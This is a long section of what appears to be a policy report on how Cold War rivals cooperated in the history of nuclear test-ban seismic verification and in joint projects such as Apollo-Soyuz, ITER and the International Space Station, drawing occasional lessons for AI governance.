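Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had carried out the Hardtack II tests, several of them underground, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that the new records from these tests contradicted the Geneva figures. Penney's network would identify 90 per cent of events only at about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, compared with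 the Geneva experts' estimate of 20 to 100. James Fisk, the chairman of the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then agreed to a second technical meeting in November and December 1959. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) uses the verbatim records to show that the scientists divided by nationality on nearly everything. Soviet experts objected to the American seismometer because it differed from the one both sides had specified in 1958. They also wanted to discard readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the structure of the upper mantle weakens the waves. The Americans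 insisted on using every reading.

These choices changed the magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of an event's seismic waves. For one test, Blanca, the Americans calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. The two delegations then fitted different formulas to the same small set of explosions, and at one kiloton the formulas differed by about half a magnitude. The Americans concluded that the network would have to sort through 25,000 earthquakes a year as large as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

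A new American theory made matters worse. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic waves up to 300 times smaller, an effect known as decoupling. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, presented the theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned" by the suggestion that their country would cheat on such a scale. They eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. The meeting ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements instead of a common conclusion.

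Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement. The data were so few, and could be treated in so many ways, that each delegation could honestly reach the answer its government preferred. Rival evaluators of AI models would face the same danger. Later measurements supported neither delegation completely. For a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2, while the relation published in 1981 gives 3.92. The comparison is rough because the delegations also disagreed about magnitude scales. Romney had estimated that each year seismologists would be unable to distinguish 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China from a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales report that the number turned out to be about zero. Decoupling proved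 real but weaker than Latter's figure implied. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) put the reduction at about 70 times for low-frequency waves and 7 to 10 times for high-frequency ones.

The Geneva network was never built, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests or include a verification system. Yet the dispute led the American government to spend heavily on seismology, which had received only about $0.7 million a year before 1960. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose earthquake records also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

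### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden proposed a standing group on the technical side of verification to keep that work going while the large powers disagreed about a full ban (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). The disarmament conference in Geneva, a forum of states from both blocs and neutral countries, set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its members were mostly seismologists appointed by their governments.

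The Group had a narrow mandate to specify a worldwide system for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. The terms of reference that Console quotes in *The GSE Story* covered data exchange between stations and data centres, the procedures those centres would need and the likely costs. For political reasons, the mandate excluded other methods, such as sampling the air for radioactive debris. The members soon settled on a design with more than 50 stations, a data exchange system, and international centres that would routinely process the data.

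They then tested the design in three worldwide trials. In the first, in 1984, participating countries mainly exchanged what the Group called Level I data, which are numbers an analyst reads from a record, such as the arrival time and height of a wave. Level II data are the recorded waveforms. The difference matters between rivals because a scientist who has the waveform can repeat the analysis instead of trusting the person who read the numbers. The Soviet government proposed exchanging Level II data in August 1986, and by 1988 the Group was reporting to the Conference on Disarmament on plans for a system that would exchange both kinds quickly and process them at international centres. A second trial followed in 1991. The third began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a comprehensive ban, and tested the system that the treaty would need.

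The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2022) that the trials formed the basis of the treaty's monitoring system, whose stations detect seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles in the air. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological centre, and Frode Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary for its whole existence, so they had reason to judge its work favourably. But the system works, and by late 2021 it had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, with 303 of its 337 planned facilities certified by its governing body. Member states receive the data and decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty.

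The Group was both durable and useful, the two criteria this report applies. It met regularly through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and ran its first trial the year after Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks. Governments risked little by keeping it because it had no power to accuse anyone, and its multilateral membership meant that no single quarrel could close it. The Group chose its own leaders and had a mandate long enough to plan trials years ahead, while national scientific institutions did most of the work. But no treaty used its results for almost twenty years, and a reviewer in 1985 could reasonably have concluded that it had no practical value.

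Brazil and Norway have since drafted a proposal for a United Nations expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, discusses the proposal.

### One magnitude, different yields

The Group worked on finding explosions and telling them from earthquakes. Estimating their size led to a separate dispute, which turned on the rock under the test sites. Seismologists relate magnitude to yield with the formula

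m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both constants by recording explosions whose yields they already know. To estimate an unknown yield, they turn the formula round:

Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

Richards and Zavales give the published constants for the two main test sites. At the Nevada Test Site, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. For the Balapan area of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, they are 4.45 and 0.75. Suppose distant stations record an explosion of magnitude 4.75. Under Nevada rock the yield would be

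Y = 10^((4.75 − 3.92) / 0.81) = 10^1.02 ≈ 10.6 kt

and under Semipalatinsk rock it would be

Y = 10^((4.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10^0.40 ≈ 2.5 kt

An explosion in Nevada therefore releases about four times as much energy as one at Semipalatinsk that produces the same signal. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly.

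| Magnitude | Yield in Nevada | Yield at Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | about 11 kt | about 2.5 kt |
| 5.68 | about 150 kt | about 44 kt |
| 6.08 | about 465 kt | about 150 kt |

The two governments nearly adopted the limit in the first row. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts estimated at 19 or 20 kilotons, and in March the Soviet government accepted the figure. Neither government knew that this limit would have restricted Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk to a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada.

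An early hint came that same March, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that it shook the ground like a 5-kiloton explosion under Rainier conditions. Latter refused to accept the statement without more details, but Richards and Zavales consider it about right. An American test in Alaska supplied firmer evidence in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an explosion that was actually 80.

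### The charge that Moscow broke the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Weapons programmes influenced the choice of limit more than seismology did. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, before Defence Secretary James Schlesinger insisted overnight on at least 150. The Senate did not approve the treaty, but both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976.

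A lawful 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude gives a yield of about 465 kilotons, three times the limit, as the table's last row shows. When the US Air Force's monitoring centre began estimating Soviet yields under the treaty in 1976, it reported tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately.

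In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that it had to correct for the difference in rock. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they chose a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested. With the published constants, the full correction for a lawful 150-kiloton test is 0.40 of a magnitude, and subtracting only half of that makes the test appear to be about 260 kilotons. The government's own constants were secret, so this calculation only illustrates the effect. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, which Van der Vink and Paine attribute to the reviewers' choice of a smaller correction.

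Even with the right correction, the estimates for a few Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Every estimate has some random error, so if a country tests close to the limit, some estimates will exceed it even if every test is below it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 such cases among more than 200 Soviet tests, all within the error it expected, and found that the same methods put about as many American tests above the limit.

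Officials often described this scatter as a loophole. Seismic estimates at the time had an uncertainty factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and a cheat could not know in advance which way the error would fall. Seismologists could also narrow the range by combining different waves. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, their combined factor is

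F = e^(ln K / √Z)

so three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. Combining them cannot remove an error that all the methods share, such as a wrong correction for the rock. The cure for that is calibration, which means recording an explosion at the site whose yield someone has measured independently.

Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, so the two accounts are not independent. Better support comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no interest in promoting a test ban. Its statisticians were among the first to conclude that Soviet yields were consistent with the limit. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, however, judged estimates from distant stations too inaccurate to verify compliance.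 That criticism was fair for uncalibrated measurements made outside the country, but it was also a reason to calibrate the test site.

### A private agreement puts instruments in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group where Paine later worked, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban.

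The project was private only on the American side, where NRDC raised the money from private donors. The Soviet partner was a state academy, which could not have let foreigners near a weapons site on its own authority. The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement on 9 July in a decision that has since been declassified, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The decision was based on a memorandum from a group that included the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the ministry that built nuclear weapons.

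On the same day, a team from the Universities of California (San Diego), Nevada (Reno) and Colorado set up the first station near Semipalatinsk, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. A press report from that month, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, described a one-year arrangement in which pairs of American scientists would take turns in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists would go to three stations around the Nevada site.

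The stations at first recorded earthquakes, background noise and chemical explosions that Soviet engineers set off to calibrate the area, because the moratorium left no nuclear tests to record. One station detected a chemical explosion of 10 tons, a hundredth of a kiloton, from 255 kilometres away while waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving. The instruments also recorded high-frequency waves, which help distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. Seismologists disagreed about how far these results applied to the rest of the Soviet Union.

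When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the American teams had to switch off their instruments during nuclear explosions. A new agreement that June moved the three stations and provided for two more. The project could show how well the region's rock carried signals, but it couldn't measure the weapons tests that Washington was complaining about.

*The Soviet-American Project*, a Russian history by Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), gives the scientists too much credit when it says they got the stalled negotiations moving and achieved what politicians could not. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the White House refused although the Soviets seemed willing. The project's lasting effect was practical, because once Moscow had allowed foreign instruments in the country, a consortium of American universities was able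 to negotiate a larger programme with the Academy in April 1988. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations working across the former Soviet Union and a similar number in the United States sending data to Russia.

### Each side measures the other's explosion

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and recorders at the surface measure how fast it shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

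CORRTEX, like seismic methods, infers the yield from the movement of rock, though American officials called it a direct measurement. It also depends on knowing exactly where the cable lies. Van der Vink and Paine note that at a depth of about 700 metres, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable shifts an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The administration gave CORRTEX an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for large tests in familiar rock. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

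In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, who still disagreed about verification. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the disagreement by experiment. Each country would explode one device at its own site while the other's scientists measured the explosion there. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

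The Nevada result embarrassed the sponsors of CORRTEX. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited by Van der Vink and Paine, the two cables measured about 155 and 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported with some pleasure that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials said that the explosion was below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. Their position was reasonable because both readings were within the method's uncertainty, but they had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests when the estimates were seismic.

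Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion from seismic waves alone. This was very close to the on-site measurements, and they concluded that it supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. The White House drew a different lesson, saying in a statement on the day of the explosion that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

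Both conclusions fit the data, since the experiment showed that the two methods roughly agreed, but it covered only one explosion at each site. Outsiders could check little more because the American government refused to release the official Soviet yields, including those of five earlier tests, even though Soviet officials had agreed to publication. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded a suitable type of wave from four of them, and the magnitudes matched the published yields to within 30 per cent.

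Negotiators wrote both methods into the treaty's new verification protocol. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could measure the shock wave at the site and use designated seismic stations on the other's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, each side could send inspectors to examine the site. The Senate consented on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes ratification to the success of the joint experiment. In February 1990, the American government had stopped repeating its charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit.

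The protocol came too late to be used on any Soviet test. The Soviet Union conducted its last one on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

### What waited for politics

By 1988 seismologists knew fairly precisely what they could detect. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Monitoring tests between 10 kilotons and 1 or 2 would require stations inside the country and rules against decoupling (muffling the explosion). Below that, nobody could yet reliably tell a muffled nuclear explosion from small earthquakes and mine blasting. The Livermore paper *Seismic verification of underground explosions* concluded that a verifiable comprehensive ban is "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small tests. The Office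 accepted the technical premise but not the conclusion, because a ban could still be worth having if the undetected tests mattered less than the ones it prevented. That judgment would depend on people's views of nuclear weapons and Soviet intentions.

Politics had blocked earlier attempts at monitoring inside the Soviet Union. In the winter of 1962 to 1963, Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. The two governments also discussed sealed automatic stations, an idea from scientists at a Pugwash conference. American officials thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides agreed on a number. In 1979 the United States offered to put a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted within months. Washington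 then withdrew the offer because the equipment fell under export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Some of the later delay was deliberate. CORRTEX works only when the testing country announces an explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that officials who hoped to slow progress towards a ban saw such limitations as advantages. Gaffney opposed a test ban, so his claim is more convincing than the same accusation from Paine. A Soviet official told Paine that Moscow went along because it did not want to offend Washington while larger arms agreements were within reach.

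A comprehensive test ban became possible only after the Soviet Union dissolved and Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing in 1992. Negotiations began in Geneva in 1994 and took about two and a half years, helped by a seismic system that the Group of Scientific Experts had already designed and was testing during the talks. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China both signed it in 1996, but neither has ratified it.

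## How did rivals build machines together without handing over their technology?

Seismologists from rival countries could study the same explosion and publish different yields, but engineers joining two spacecraft in orbit had to agree on connecting parts that fit. American and Soviet engineers did this in the Apollo-Soyuz Test Project, which their governments agreed to in May 1972. On 17 July 1975 an Apollo and a Soyuz docked, and over the next two days the crews visited each other's ships.

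The fullest account is *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), the official history that the American space agency, NASA, commissioned. The Ezells watched the joint meetings in Houston and read the American team's mail. Soviet officials declined to discuss history with them, so the book tells the American side. The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* fills in some of the Soviet side from ministry papers that the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, released 45 years after the flight.

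### Specifying only where the machines meet

In April 1972 George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, went to Moscow without publicity. He was sure that a joint flight was technically possible, but not sure that two such different organisations could manage one. The Soviets had planned to use their Salyut space station, but they unexpectedly told him that a second docking port would cost too much and offered a Soyuz, the smaller ship that carried crews, instead. Low accepted quickly. His report, quoted in a later NASA timeline, mentioned another possible motive, that the United States would have no station of its own to offer a Soviet crew in return. He still thought the official reason was probably true.

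The talks then stalled over wording, and passages that seemed settled in English had a different meaning when translated back from Russian. Low warned that he would advise Nixon against the flight unless the two sides agreed on an organisation, a set of documents and a schedule. They signed 17 points, which Ezell and Ezell print in full. Each country's control centre would direct its own ship and consult the other on anything that affected both. In an emergency, the commander of the host ship would choose among responses both countries had approved beforehand.

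Five joint working groups did the engineering, each with an American and a Soviet chairman. They covered mission planning, guidance, docking gear, communications and life support. Two technical directors, Glynn Lunney in Houston and Konstantin Bushuyev in Moscow, oversaw the groups and spoke regularly by telephone. Only about a hundred Americans and at most two hundred Soviets met face to face.

The groups recorded their agreements in numbered Interacting Equipment Documents. Number 50004 set out the dimensions of the docking gear, and number 50003 was a plan for testing scale models of it. Others covered cabin air, outside lights and docking targets. Engineers usually call this kind of document an interface document. It states what one machine must present to another, such as a shape, force, pressure or radio frequency, but not how the machine produces it. For AI, a comparable document might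 specify the questions in a test, the tools a model may use and the scoring, while each laboratory ran the test privately on its own models.

Document 50004 grew out of four sheets of drawings that engineers made together in Houston in the spring of 1972. Two Americans drew the rings, a Soviet engineer drew the latches, and a third American checked that the dimensions matched. William Creasy, who led the American designers, joked that the drawings broke both countries' drawing conventions. *The Partnership* records five later updates, which mostly added tolerances.

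Life support was harder to confine to an interface. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz held ordinary air at full pressure, so a cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked decompression sickness. NASA's contractor built a docking module that served as an airlock, and the Soviets agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz by about a third during the joint flight. To design the module, the Americans had to know how Soyuz made its air. In July 1972 the two Soviet specialists in Houston could not say whether their own diagram showed the present system or a proposed one. The Americans continued to believe that Soyuz carried bottled nitrogen to replace leaked gas. Ezell and Ezell report that the Americans learned only much later that it carried no spare gas, which explained why Soviet engineers kept pleading with them to make the American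 hardware more airtight.

### A docking mechanism without fixed roles

Earlier docking systems had a probe on one ship and a cone on the other, so two ships with probes could not dock. The new mechanism was "androgynous", meaning that both halves were alike where they met and either could be the active one. The active ship extended a ring with three solid guides, which slid between the guides on the other ship and lined the two up. Latches on the ring gripped the other ship while shock absorbers softened the impact. A winch then pulled the ring back in, and a second set of latches locked the ships together and compressed the seals.

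American engineers had wanted four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. Hydraulic absorbers are most likely to fail by leaking, and losing one matters less when there are eight. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet designer, preferred three guides and six electromechanical absorbers. These tend to fail by jamming, so using fewer reduced the risk. Both teams reasoned correctly about their own hardware. According to Ezell and Ezell, they chose the Soviet layout as the starting point because the Soviets had already invested in it and the Americans had not. The capture latches followed the American design and the structural latches followed the Soviet one. Each country built whatever shock absorbers it liked, as long as they absorbed the required force.

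Jenks points out in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the engineers knew their design had political as well as technical aims. Neither country would have wanted to fly the passive half on television. Apollo was the active ship at the first docking in July 1975. The ships later separated and docked again with Soyuz active.

Testing alternated between the countries. Engineers tested two-fifths-scale models in Moscow in December 1972, put full-size mechanisms through fourteen weeks of tests in 1973, and ran further trials in Houston and Moscow in 1974. In December 1974 two cosmonauts flew a complete rehearsal, Soyuz 16, with a ring on the nose that imitated Apollo's. Moscow offered to tell NASA about the launch five days ahead if NASA kept it from the press. Lunney replied that he would rather not be told, because NASA could not conceal an activity it was taking part in.

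### What the Soviets had to reveal

In June 1971 the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 died during their return to Earth. The public Soviet report said only that the cabin had lost pressure because its sealing had failed. The American astronauts who would visit a Soyuz four years later needed a fuller explanation. For two years the Americans collected contradictory hints, partly because the Russian word in the report could mean either a failed seal or a loss of air.

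In August 1973 Lunney complained to Bushuyev that technical papers were arriving up to nine months late. He asked for a written account of the Soyuz 11 accident and proposed that the two sides exchange such information as a matter of policy. At a review in Moscow that October, requested by Low, Bushuyev described the accident in full. Twelve explosive charges that should have separated two parts of the ship in sequence had fired at once. The shock opened a valve at an altitude of 168 kilometres, and the crew died within about 30 seconds. Bushuyev also explained how Soviet engineers had changed the valve and tested the changes in flight. Ezell and Ezell report that specialists in Houston found his account consistent with the telemetry figures he gave them. Participants believed he had needed to persuade many people at home before he could release the information.

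Soviet officials told the truth about the accident the Americans had to understand, but they gave false answers about spacecraft outside the project that they wanted to keep secret. At the same review, Low asked about two other flights from 1973. Boris Petrov, the Soviet chairman, told him that Salyut 2 was never meant to carry a crew and that Cosmos 557 had nothing to do with human spaceflight. In fact, Salyut 2 was a military station meant for a crew, and Cosmos 557 was a civilian station that had failed soon after launch.

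The Soviets also withheld details they could have shared without harm. In July 1972 the Americans argued for hours that Apollo should launch first, so that it could wait in orbit if the Soviet launch failed. That night an interpreter read a Soviet document aloud to one of the Americans, who learned from it that the Soviets would have a second Soyuz ready. This removed the reason for launching Apollo first, and nobody in Houston ever found out why the Soviets had not mentioned it.

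The Soviet civilian space programme shared its factories and design bureaus with the missile programme, so the ministry set aside particular people and places for work with the Americans. An order of December 1972 set up a new control centre at a secret institute near Moscow, which Americans could enter but not move around freely. The ministry listed the employees who could meet them and took those employees off military work, under KGB supervision. Bushuyev, whom the Americans knew as a professor at the Academy of Sciences, was a senior designer at the bureau that built Soyuz and had worked on missiles since 1946.

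NASA's independent safety panel still had no first-hand data on Soyuz when it reported in February 1975. According to *The Partnership*, the panel relied on the judgment of the Americans who worked with the Soviets, and concluded that the joint phase was about as safe as earlier flights in Earth orbit. Before the panel met Bushuyev, Lunney's interpreter carefully explained what the panel was. Russian has one word for safety and security, so a Soviet engineer could easily have taken a "safety panel" for an intelligence body. The Chinese word *anquan* also has both meanings, so American and Chinese officials who discuss AI have to clarify which one they mean.

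### The argument over a giveaway

American critics complained that Soyuz was too crude to be safe and that the Soviets would take American technology. Senator William Proxmire made both arguments. In July 1975 he released testimony from Carl Duckett, a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who doubted that Soviet controllers could handle two missions at once, since another crew was already in orbit.

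Duckett was less worried about technology. According to the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), he told senators in a closed session six weeks before the flight that Soviet gains would be "fairly minimal" because so much about Apollo was already public. He thought the Soviets would benefit most from seeing how efficiently Americans trained. He also expected very few technical benefits for the United States and said the case for the flight had to be political, but he did not persuade Proxmire.

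Christopher Kraft, who ran the Houston centre, later gave a similar answer. He thought the Soviets might have learned how NASA managed a programme but doubted that they could apply it. NASA had lent them an Apollo radio, but it was about to replace that model, and the Soviets could not have manufactured the components. Kraft had an obvious interest in defending the project. The CIA's estimate deserves more weight, because the agency's job was to worry about Soviet gains and it made the estimate after most of the technical exchange had taken place. The declassified Soviet papers show managers anxious about delays and about guarding their own secrets, but these papers cover launch preparations and would be unlikely to record espionage.

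The Americans learned things too. Kraft said NASA found out much about the Soviet programme that it would otherwise have missed. After the flight, the Smithsonian museum in Washington displayed a full-size model of the Soyuz, and American intelligence officers came in one evening and measured it.

Kraft argued in his foreword to the official history that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory, because building one took years of accumulated experience. The need for experience protects AI much less, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

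### Twenty years without a successor

The fixed launch date was one of the project's great strengths. Ezell and Ezell contrast it with the arms talks, which had no deadline and could drift. Once both countries had promised to fly in July 1975, engineers had to finish the hardware, and neither government could easily stall. Soviet ministry papers show that officials feared finishing the Soviet half late would embarrass the country abroad. They were also hard on technical failures, and in July 1974 the minister in charge, Sergei Afanasyev, formally reprimanded Bushuyev for design errors after an uncrewed test ship returned to Earth unguided.

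After the date had passed, nothing compelled either side to continue. The Americans had tried since 1973 to discuss further missions, but Bushuyev said he did not have enough staff to do so while preparing the flight. Valentin Glushko took over the Soyuz design bureau in May 1974 and within a week got permission to explore a second docking in 1976 or 1977. By then NASA was closing its Apollo production line, and its next crewed ship, the Space Shuttle, did not reach orbit until 1981. The two countries discussed docking a Shuttle with a Salyut, but relations worsened over the Cuban and Soviet intervention in Angola and then collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan.

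Less prominent joint work fared better. American biologists put four experiments on a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 782, in 1975. They kept flying experiments on its successors, including one launched in December 1983, after the space agreement had lapsed. These flights needed no American spacecraft and attracted little attention from politicians.

American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until June 1995, when the Shuttle Atlantis reached the Russian station Mir. By then the Soviet Union was gone, and Washington wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed as well as gain experience of long flights. The United States bought the Shuttle's docking mechanism from Russia, where Syromyatnikov's bureau had developed it from the 1975 one, so the technology did eventually pass from one country to the other. Shuttle-Mir again used numbered working groups with a chairman from each country,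 as Apollo-Soyuz had. According to a later NASA report, Gary Johnson, a safety engineer on Apollo-Soyuz, went on to chair the American side of joint safety groups for Shuttle-Mir and the International Space Station.

The Apollo-Soyuz cooperation therefore did not last, but engineers continued to use its docking design. Related mechanisms still join the Russian and American halves of the space station. China's crewed ships also use a closely related design, although a 2011 American law bars NASA from most direct cooperation with China.

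### Fusion on paper

Fusion researchers spent those years designing a machine that nobody built. They want to produce energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, usually in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot gas. Soviet physicists invented the tokamak, and Western physicists doubted the temperatures they reported until a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969 and measured them.

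*INTOR*, from ITER, the organisation building the present international fusion reactor, traces the joint effort to a June 1973 meeting between Nixon and Brezhnev. The International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) workshop first met in Vienna on 23 November 1978. Over the next decade, hundreds of scientists and engineers from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe took part. They worked in their own countries on problems such as superconducting coils and the heat load on the chamber, then met to compare results and set the next tasks. The work continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crises of 1983.

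Politicians had little reason to stop INTOR. Each country paid its own researchers, no hardware crossed a border, and the International Atomic Energy Agency hosted the work in Vienna. The research also had few direct military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union kept up direct contacts as well. A photograph published with *Michael Roberts*, ITER's interview with a former American fusion official, shows a joint US-Soviet committee in Moscow in September 1985. But INTOR was a paper study, and it could go on indefinitely without anyone deciding to build the reactor.

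Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a large joint project in a field without military implications, supplied the political push. His scientific adviser, Yevgeny Velikhov, had led the Soviet fusion programme since 1973. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* quotes Velikhov as later admitting that he realised during INTOR that foreign interest could help his own programme, and "made use of this situation". Gorbachev put the idea to Reagan at the Geneva summit in November 1985. The four partners agreed a year later to design a reactor together, and ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* reports that INTOR was folded into the new project in 1987. The new project's design was very close to INTOR's, so the years of work on paper had not been wasted.

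Conceptual design began in 1988. According to ITER's *History*, the members approved the final design in 2001. They had found an earlier version too expensive. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. In 2006, seven members, including China, the United States and Russia, signed the agreement to build ITER in France.

Members of the ITER fusion project contribute mostly components instead of cash. Every member wanted its own industry to learn how to make the difficult parts, so the negotiators split even single systems between countries. Six members produced superconducting material for the magnets, and European and South Korean companies are making the nine sectors of the vacuum chamber. A central office has to fit these parts together although it does not employ the people who make them, and a manufacturer's problem in one country delays installation for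 everyone.

In 2022 ITER's engineers found that the edges of the first chamber sectors were too far from the specified shape to weld as planned, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. They had to lift out a sector they had already installed. The members had expected to start the machine in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers put the start of full research at 2034 and operation with the final fuel at 2039, and estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion. A first-of-its-kind machine would have run late under any arrangement, and the pandemic added delays, so no one can say how much of the delay and extra cost came from dividing the hardware among the members. But ITER's seven members have to fit their parts together at thousands of interfaces, while Apollo-Soyuz had one main mechanical interface between two builders.

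### Partners who need each other's parts

The members of the International Space Station, which has been in orbit since 1998, depend on each other more than the Apollo-Soyuz partners did. Russian engines raise the station's orbit and help steer it, while American solar panels supply much of the power on the Russian side. If either country left abruptly, both could lose the station, whereas cancelling Apollo-Soyuz would have meant losing a single flight.

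Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this arrangement. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Western sanctions ended cooperation. In July, his successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. That month NASA and Roscosmos also agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that each half of the station would always have someone aboard who could run it, even if one country's ships were grounded. Russia later committed to staying until 2028.

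Dependence did not protect every project. The European Space Agency had a Mars rover ready to launch in 2022 on a Russian rocket with a Russian landing platform. It suspended the mission within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, then ended the partnership and postponed the launch until 2028. Engineers can replace the Russian parts while the rover is in storage, but a space station with people aboard has to keep operating. ITER was an intermediate case. Its members kept Russia in the project, and a large Russian magnet coil reached the site in France early in 2023.

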